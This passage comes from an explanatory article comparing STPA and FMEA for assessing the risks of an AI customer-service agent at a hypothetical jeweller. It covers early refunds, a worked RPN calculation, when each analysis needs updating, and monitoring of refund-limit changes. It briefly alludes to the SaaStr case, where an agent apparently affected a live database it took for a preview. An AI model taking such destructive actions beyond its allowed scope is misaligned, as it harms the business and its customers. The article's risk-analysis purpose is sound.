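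However, an STPA depends on an accurate diagram. If SaaStr's team had drawn one from memory, the diagram would probably have shown separate preview and live databases, and the analysis could have missed the danger. The method also depends on the analyst's expertise, particularly in the third step, so experts can still disagree, as they do with FMEA.

### When to combine them

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes the two methods as complementary, and they fit together best in sequence. Rismani and colleagues recommend starting STPA earlier, because it is harder to change how parts interact than to change one part. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, similarly recommend methods that need no probabilities while data are scarce, and a shift towards estimated frequencies as data accumulate. (They count FMECA among the former, but an occurrence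 score based on logs belongs with the latter.)

The jeweller could therefore use STPA before launch to find unsafe sequences and write rules against them. After launch, it could add an unsafe command to the FMEA worksheet if software can recognise it in the logs. An early refund qualifies, because the software only has to compare two timestamps.

Suppose a trial run without the payment rule produces 30 early refunds in 10,000 requests. That rate of 0.3% gives an occurrence score of 2 on the jeweller's bands. With a severity score of 9 and a detection score of 10, the RPN is 180, which is below the 240 for insufficient calls in the original worksheet. The jeweller should probably still fix early refunds first, because the payment rule might take a day to build and would block all of them.

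As with the gift-card orders, the overall rate could rise without any change in the agent. For example, if all 30 early refunds went to customers who were not signed in, allowing purchases without an account would probably lead to more early refunds.

The two analyses also need updating at different times. A new prompt can change every error rate on the worksheet but usually doesn't affect the control diagram. When the jeweller gives the agent a new tool or permission, the diagram needs revising too, because the agent can now combine its commands in new ways.

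Some unsafe commands do not belong on the worksheet. A repeated refund may already be listed as an error pattern, and a second row would count it twice. Other commands are too rare or too hard to count. For example, a manager might raise the agent's refund limit without telling the person who maintains the fraud check. This may happen once in two years, so any occurrence score would be a guess. It is more useful to have the software notify that person whenever the limit changes.
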